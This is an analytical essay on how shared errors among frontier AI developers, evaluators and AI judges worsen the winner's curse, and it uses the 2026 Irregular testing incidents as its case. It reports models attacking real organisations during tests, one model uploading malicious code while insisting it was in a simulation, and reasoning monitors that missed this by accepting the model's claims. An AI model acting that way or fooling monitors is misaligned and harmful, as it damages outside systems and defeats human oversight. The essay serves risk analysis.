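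**Sharing information.** Averaging the estimates is the best of these remedies, but its advantage over one party's judgment falls from 20 percentage points to 3 at ρ = 0.8. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. At ρ = 0.8, five companies are as informative as 1.2 independent ones, and no number of companies would exceed 1.25. Adding one equally accurate evaluator whose errors are independent of the companies' would raise the group's result from 74% to 83%.

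Pooling estimates can do harm if the group ignores the correlation between them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of ten research papers by one AI agent, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). Relying on a few key papers chosen by an agent would reduce the problem, but it would require more trust in that agent's choice.

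If nobody knows how the sources are correlated, a cautious group may do best to rely on only one of them. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) proves that for a choice between two actions with two possible states of the world, using only the best source gives the highest guaranteed payoff when the correlation could take any form. This is a worst-case result, and a group that knew its sources were only moderately correlated could do better by averaging them.

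Bostrom and colleagues say that a majority vote will reduce bias if the individual biases are at least partly independent, and suggest that parties who cannot communicate could imagine how a vote would go. The imagined vote is a weaker check when the parties share error. If one party wrongly considers the action with a value of −1 to be beneficial, the chance that any given other party makes the same mistake is 16% when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 39% at ρ = 0.5 and 62% at ρ = 0.8.

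Better evidence for each voter can make their votes less independent. In *Jury Theorems* (2016), Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters' competence and independence are in fundamental tension. If every company adopted the most accurate available test, for example, each would judge better, but a vote among them would add less. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List note that jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence, which violates the independence assumption of the classical jury theorem.

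**Deferring to one decision-maker.** Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting the tallest party decide. This prevents the most optimistic party from deciding by default, and its result does not depend on the correlation ρ. A regulator that decided for all the companies would have the same advantage, but would do no better than one company if it relied on the same tests.

A better example is the moratorium that American microbiologists adopted in 1974 on research that combined DNA from different organisms. It lasted until attendees at a 1975 conference had discussed the safety concerns and agreed on guidelines. Such a pause reduces shared error only if somebody uses the time to collect evidence the parties did not already have.

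### Existing institutions and the historical record

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society's institutions already manage the problem in many areas. Suppose a researcher uses computer screening to find a promising malaria drug, and the screening also flags possible side effects. The researcher should still pass the drug on, even though many others are doing similar searches, because later stages of development exist to find side effects.

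Armstrong makes exceptions for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and says that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, falls under all three. The drug example also depends on the later stages producing new evidence. A clinical trial can reveal a side effect that the screening software missed and would miss again if rerun.

The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, have often done great good. It argues that conformity, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things already hold people back too much.

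Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might not have made the world better. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset excessive deference to authority, which may have weakened since. In the 2013 working paper, they add that the good record could be luck. Many separate decisions to pursue science and innovation may have been "in effect" a single bet, because their outcomes were correlated. A long list of successes would then be weaker evidence than it seems, just as results from five companies are when all five use the same test.

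A comment on the essay raises a different objection. If 90% of a population take their opinion from one guru, an action the guru favours has majority support and so seems safe from the curse, but the majority is only repeating one judgment. Suppose ninety people repeat the guru's estimate, and ten others who all disagree with it make independent estimates that are each as accurate as the guru's. Together the ninety should count as one estimate and the ten as ten, but a simple vote would favour the guru's side by nine to one.

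The comment's advice is "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that people should form their own views but combine them before taking important actions. The table of cures supports both halves. If five parties at ρ = 0.8 switch to independent but equally accurate estimates, their result improves from 73% to 88% when they decide by majority vote, but falls from 68% to 53% when each continues to act alone on any estimate above zero.

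## How far the model fits frontier AI developers

To apply the model to AI developers, we need to know roughly how much error they share (ρ) and whether they make decisions for the reasons the model assumes. ρ is unknown for the companies' own estimates of catastrophic risk. Measuring it would require several companies' numerical estimates of the same risks, and either known outcomes or an independent evaluator's estimates to compare them with. The existing evidence is less direct. Four companies relied on the same faulty tests in 2026, and researchers have measured how often AI systems make the same mistakes.

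### Four companies and one testing contractor

The security company Irregular tests AI models before developers release them to see how well they can carry out cyberattacks. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during its tests.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one test in which the model played the accomplice of a malicious employee who wanted data from a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company without noticing that it matched a real internet domain, and they accidentally left the test environment connected to the internet. In a handful of runs, the model found the real domain, mistook it for part of the exercise and attacked it.

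| Developer | Date of disclosure (2026) | What its models broke into during Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, with a further incident later | Systems of three organisations, then more in the further incident |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One real website |
| Meta | Early August | One outside service |
| Google | 18 September | Systems of three companies |

The developers' own statements show that they shared a contractor. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names the contractor as Irregular and says neither company had known about the misconfiguration. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had told it of related incidents at other developers in the same testing environment. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.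 Google confirmed that Gemini's intrusions happened during Irregular's tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. According to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), Irregular has since confirmed that all four disclosures concern one issue, which it told the developers about in late July.

The accounts differ on how much of the problem the developers shared. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents. Anthropic's later assessment adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, also in a test by the same contractor. The faulty internet connection therefore seems to have affected several scenarios, and the unlucky company name only some of them. An outside critic quoted in The Record complained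 that nothing in Irregular's post is "falsifiable by an outside reader".

### What the shared contractor implies about ρ

We can treat each developer's choice to run these tests as a small version of the release decision. The models ran without some of their usual safeguards, so the tests were safe only if the models could not reach the internet. All four developers shared the mistaken belief that the models had no internet access, and they ran the tests.

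Irregular had four customers, but this provided little protection. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from January, yet the problem came to light only in July. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that hacking-test logs are full of suspicious activity anyway. A developer that assumed the internet was out of reach had little reason to look for real victims when it reviewed its results.

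The intrusions were too rare to change average test scores much, so the case does not show that the developers misjudged how capable their models were. But Irregular's work is also used in risk assessments. In a press release, Irregular says that OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports published with new models, cite its evaluations for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. It also says that the UK government and Anthropic use its SOLVE scoring system, which Anthropic used to vet Claude 4 for cyber risks. A mistake in that scoring could shift several estimates of cyber risk in the same direction.

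Even that would be only part of a catastrophic risk estimate, which also depends on safeguards, on what people do with a system and on how the system behaves when nobody is watching. If the error in a company's overall estimate is the sum of four independent errors of equal variance, and companies share only the error about cyber capabilities, then ρ is 0.25. ρ would be much higher if they also relied on the same research for the other three.

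A second evaluator's errors may not be independent of the first's, because both can omit the same thing without copying each other, like the two appraisers who both forget to check for flood damage. OpenAI's statement also covers a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models from OpenAI and another developer took 19 unauthorised actions. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet but had not explicitly told them how they could use the connection. Irregular's tests also lacked instructions about what a model could do on the open internet, because everyone thought the models could not reach it.

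### Correlated errors among AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems, which can also make the developers' errors correlated. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents to about 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

An AI judge can also pick up an error from the model it is judging. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

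Li and Hai measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. They had 28 language models approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and collected 174,384 votes. Because the right answers were known, they could identify the pattern of errors and estimate how strongly the models' underlying scores would have to be correlated to produce it.

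| Judges compared | Estimated error correlation |
|---|---|
| One model sampled repeatedly | Median 1.00, mean 0.84 |
| Open-weight models from different families, good cases | About 0.58 |
| Open-weight models from different families, bad cases | About 0.60 |

Asking one model three times and taking the majority answer gained almost nothing. Using models from different families helped more, but five judges giving numerical estimates with an error correlation of 0.6 would be only as informative as 1.5 independent judges. Adding more judges could never raise that above 1.7. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of even an unlimited number of judges would be wrong 14% of the time.

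Using judges from different developers may not be enough to avoid shared errors. After adjusting for task and model capability, Li and Hai could not establish that models from the same family shared more errors on bad cases than models from different families did.

Better judges can still share most of their remaining errors. Beaumaster and Schrater tested how well copies of one model work out a teammate's hidden preferences or habits from its behaviour. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. Most of the reduction was therefore in errors the copies did not share. When one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong about half the time for the weaker model and about four times in five for the stronger one.

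These figures describe how AI judges behave on questions with known answers. Some of the correlation may come from questions that are hard for every judge, and nobody knows whether questions about catastrophic risk are hard in the same way. A developer's estimate also reflects its staff's judgment, private test results and experience, which could make ρ lower for developers than for the judges.

### Whether people adopt the errors of AI forecasts

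Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied forecasts, which are closer to risk estimates. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so they also shared a bias.

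Part of the correlation arises because all the forecasts are compared with the same outcome, not because forecasters share mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. If an event with a 70% chance does not happen, everyone who correctly forecast 70% has the same error of 0.7.

We can roughly remove this part by treating the site's crowd forecast as the best available and looking at how the models departed from it. The crowd's mean squared error was 0.084, and the models' averaged 0.175. If the models' departures from the crowd had been uncorrelated, their errors would still have had a correlation of about 0.5. The measured 0.77 implies that the departures were themselves correlated at about 0.5. This is still substantial, but three models with that correlation are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, compared with 1.2 at 0.77.

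Spiro then looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it cannot rule one out. It also compared forecasts from early 2023 with predictions by models that came out later, so the forecasters could not have consulted those models.

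Before ChatGPT, people already overestimated and underestimated on the same kinds of question as the models did, although this comparison rests on only five categories. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, a developer could share an error with its AI judges without ever having relied on them, and replacing the AI judges with people would not remove the error.

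### Where developers' judgments differ

The developers drew different conclusions from the incidents in Irregular's tests. Google does not consider Gemini's behaviour a case of misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In July, Anthropic similarly described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe it was in a simulation. But it later concluded that Claude had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way to justify continuing. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

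Anthropic now says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Another developer could make the same mistake if it reads its model's reasoning in the same way. But Google and Anthropic may also disagree because their models behaved differently. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said Gemini stopped on its own in all three cases. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company and continued.

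The developers' responses also differed. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, while Google said it had worked with its testing partner to adjust the procedures. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. According to the Hindustan Times, the call set off a broader debate about the risks and what to do about them.

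Companies' public positions are a poor measure of their private risk estimates. Two companies could both support a slowdown that binds their rivals even if their estimates are very different. They could also share an estimate and disagree about a slowdown because one is further behind. And a company may believe that everyone should slow down but still refuse to do so alone.

Even real disagreement about risk would show only that ρ is below 1. At ρ = 0.8, the typical gap between two companies' estimates is still 45% as large as it would be with independent errors. Companies can argue in public about how dangerous a system is without noticing a larger error they all share.

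### Several winners and no price

An oil lease goes to one company, but several AI companies can release similar systems, and the first to do so may have been the earliest to finish rather than the most optimistic. Suppose the first mover is the company with the highest sum of its error and an unrelated measure of its readiness, and that both vary equally. With five companies, the selection effect is then weaker but still present, with the first mover's error averaging 0.82 standard deviations above zero, compared with 1.16 if optimism alone decided.

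A release also has no price, so the results about revenue do not apply to developers, and a developer that doubts its estimate cannot offer less, as a bidder could. It can limit the damage in other ways, such as by releasing a system to a few customers first or removing a dangerous capability. A developer therefore has more options than releasing or withholding the system, the two that a single threshold suggests.

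Without a price, developers also lack a source of discipline. An oil company that keeps overpaying runs out of money, but a developer that underestimates a danger may gain customers for a long time before anything goes wrong.

### Private gains and harm to others

So far, each company has wanted to act only when the action benefits everyone. Suppose instead that a release brings the company a private gain, g, mostly by taking business from rivals, so that it adds nothing to the total. The company also takes account of a fraction, s, of the release's net value to everyone else and itself, V. If the gain depends on being the only company to release, it goes ahead when

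E[V] > −g/s

where E[V] is its best estimate of V given its own evidence and the assumption that the others hold back. With no private gain, the right-hand side is zero. If the gain is $1 billion and the company takes account of only a tenth of the consequences, it will release a system that it expects to do up to $10 billion of net harm.

The table shows how the private gain changes the thresholds for five companies when g/s = 1, the prior mean of V is −1, and V and the total error each have a variance of 1. The gain has the same effect as adding 1 to V, so each threshold with the gain is 1 lower than the threshold for a prior mean of 0 and no gain.

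| ρ | Threshold with no private gain | Threshold with the private gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | 1.41 | −0.48 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Every company in this table corrects perfectly for both the winner's curse and shared error. Even so, if a system's true value is −1, the chance that at least one company releases it rises from about 2% without the private gain to 50% with it, whether the companies' errors are independent or fully shared.

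Better evidence does not solve this problem. If the companies knew V exactly, there would be no curse to correct, but they would still release every system with a value between −1 and 0, which is 34% of all systems in this example. Reducing that share requires changing g or s. A rule that made developers pay for the harm they cause would raise s, and an agreement to delay releases together would lower what each could gain by going first.

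The incentive is stronger if a company can earn the gain even when a rival also releases, and if the first release does all the damage. The company's restraint then matters only when everyone else holds back. If π is the probability that they do, the condition becomes

E[V] > −g/(sπ)

A 50% chance that a rival will act anyway therefore doubles the net harm the company will accept. If companies have similar estimates, a company inclined to release will expect its rivals to be inclined to release too, so π will be low. Correlation makes the winner's curse milder but can weaken this reason for restraint.

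A catastrophe would also harm developers' own staff and shareholders, which is a good reason not to set s at zero, especially for the worst outcomes. But even people who would die in a catastrophe may give their own deaths more weight than everyone else's, and many lesser harms would fall mainly on outsiders. In the Irregular case, 15 real systems ran the malicious package that Claude had uploaded, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic bore some of the harm, since it had to stop its evaluations and account for what happened, but other organisations' systems and data were exposed.

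A company may also go ahead because it believes a rival would build the same system less safely. It is then estimating the difference between its own release and the rival's, which is a different quantity from V, and its judgment of the rival's competence may be biased in its own favour. Asking how optimistic the company is about AI in general will not reveal that bias.

### Races in which the losers also pay

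The losers of an ordinary auction keep their money, but a company that loses a race to build an AI system has already spent its research budget. Economists model this kind of competition as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid and only the highest bidder wins.

In the earlier private-value example, five bidders had values of up to $100 million, and one with a value of $50 million bid $40 million and won one time in sixteen. In an all-pay auction, the same bidder would bid only $2.5 million, because it would pay whether it won or lost. Its average payment would be the same in both auctions. A bidder with a value of $90 million would bid $47 million, and about a third of the time it would pay that amount and win nothing.

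In 1997, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended Milgrom and Weber's theory to all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. They showed that, under certain conditions, bidders with affiliated signals pay at least as much in total in an all-pay auction as in a first-price one. A company with a higher estimate expects stronger rivals, so any given bid is less likely to win. In a first-price auction, that also makes the company less likely to have to pay the bid, but in an all-pay auction it pays regardless. The extra payment is revenue for a seller, but in a technology race it may be spending that nobody recovers.

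Shared error can make a race wasteful even when there is no winner's curse. Suppose two companies both believe being first is worth $100 million. In equilibrium, each spends a random amount between zero and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. A company that spends $60 million then wins 60% of the time and earns $60 million on average, so it breaks even, as it would with any other amount in that range. Together, the companies spend an average of $100 million. If both mistakenly value the prize at $120 million, they spend an average of $120 million and lose $20 million between them.

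A company in a race can also bid by giving up caution, for example by shortening its safety tests. Its bid then consists partly of risks to other people. If the competitors all overestimate the prize, they all take more of these risks, including the companies that never finish the race, even if none of them is unusually optimistic.

Companies in a race also have to judge how close their rivals are. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager have studied how information about rivals' capabilities affects risk in international technology races. This information is separate from evidence about V, but it can also contain shared errors. If every company overestimates its rivals' progress, all of them may hurry for no reason, and each will take the others' haste as confirmation that they are close.

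### Different priors and selection into the industry

Milgrom and Weber's bidders have the same prior beliefs and differ only in their evidence. AI developers may disagree before they see any test results, because they have different views of how technology usually turns out or how easy it is to control a powerful system. A company that attributes its rivals' caution to unreasonable pessimism will not treat that caution as evidence, so it has no reason to raise its threshold in response.

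Developers are also unlikely to be a random sample of people who have considered the question. Someone who thinks that building powerful AI does more harm than good has less reason to found an AI company, work for one or invest in one. Suppose V is −1 and thirty groups consider entering, each with an unbiased estimate of V whose independent error has a standard deviation of 1. If those with estimates above zero enter, about five will do so, and their estimates will average about +0.5.

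All five companies agree that the technology is beneficial, so comparing their estimates would not reveal the mistake. A company that corrected for the winner's curse by counting only these five would correct too little. The highest of five randomly chosen estimates is 1.16 standard deviations too high on average, while the highest of thirty is 2.04 too high. The company should also count the groups that stayed out, although it may not know how many there were.

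Selection can also work in the other direction. Some people join the industry because they are worried about AI and want to influence how it develops, and they may be more pessimistic than the average outsider. A survey of developers alone could not measure the net effect, because it would omit everyone who decided against entering.

### Learning from rivals' releases and accidents

In the simplest version of the model, everyone decides once, at the same time. Real developers release systems repeatedly and can learn from one another. The Irregular case shows how quickly one company's accident can expose an error that others share.

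On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own transcripts two days later, found three incidents by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about the intrusion in OpenAI's tests with the contractor. OpenAI's disclosure thus seems to have helped reveal another of its own accidents, through a competitor's search.

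In the working model, a disclosed accident can provide evidence about the shared error, C, which comparing estimates cannot. Its value to other companies depends on how fast they learn of it. Google did not publicly confirm its incidents until 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular says it informed the developers. Outside scrutiny can also help. While assembling material for an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some transcripts, and then found the January incident.

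Releases without accidents are less informative. Suppose systems of a certain kind have a 50% chance of being safe, and if they are dangerous, each release has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident. Ten releases without an accident lower the probability that the systems are dangerous only from 50% to 37%. If each new system is more capable than the last, past releases provide even less reassurance. Learning from experience also fails if a catastrophe leaves nobody able to correct the mistake.

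### The case for keeping the model

The winner's curse can affect AI developers despite the many ways their situation differs from an auction. It requires only that parties with higher estimates are more likely to act, which is hard to avoid if estimates influence decisions at all. It does not depend on a price, a single winner or selfish bidders. Competition probably explains some risky releases, but even a group of developers with no private gains would be exposed to the winner's curse.

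The model also helps distinguish three possible causes of a harmful release. If one company was unusually optimistic, the others could have prevented the release by sharing their estimates or requiring joint approval. If the companies shared an error, they would have needed new evidence to prevent it. If the company knew about the harm and released the system anyway, better estimates would not have helped. An outsider who sees only the release cannot tell these causes apart, so a record of what each company believed beforehand would be valuable.

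Such a record could also provide a first measurement of ρ. Before each release, several developers and an outside evaluator could separately write down probabilities for events that will be settled within months, such as whether anyone breaks a particular safeguard. After enough releases, one could calculate how much of their error they share. The result might not apply to catastrophic risks, which nobody can score this way. But if the developers shared most of their error on ordinary questions, it would be rash to assume that their errors were independent on harder ones.
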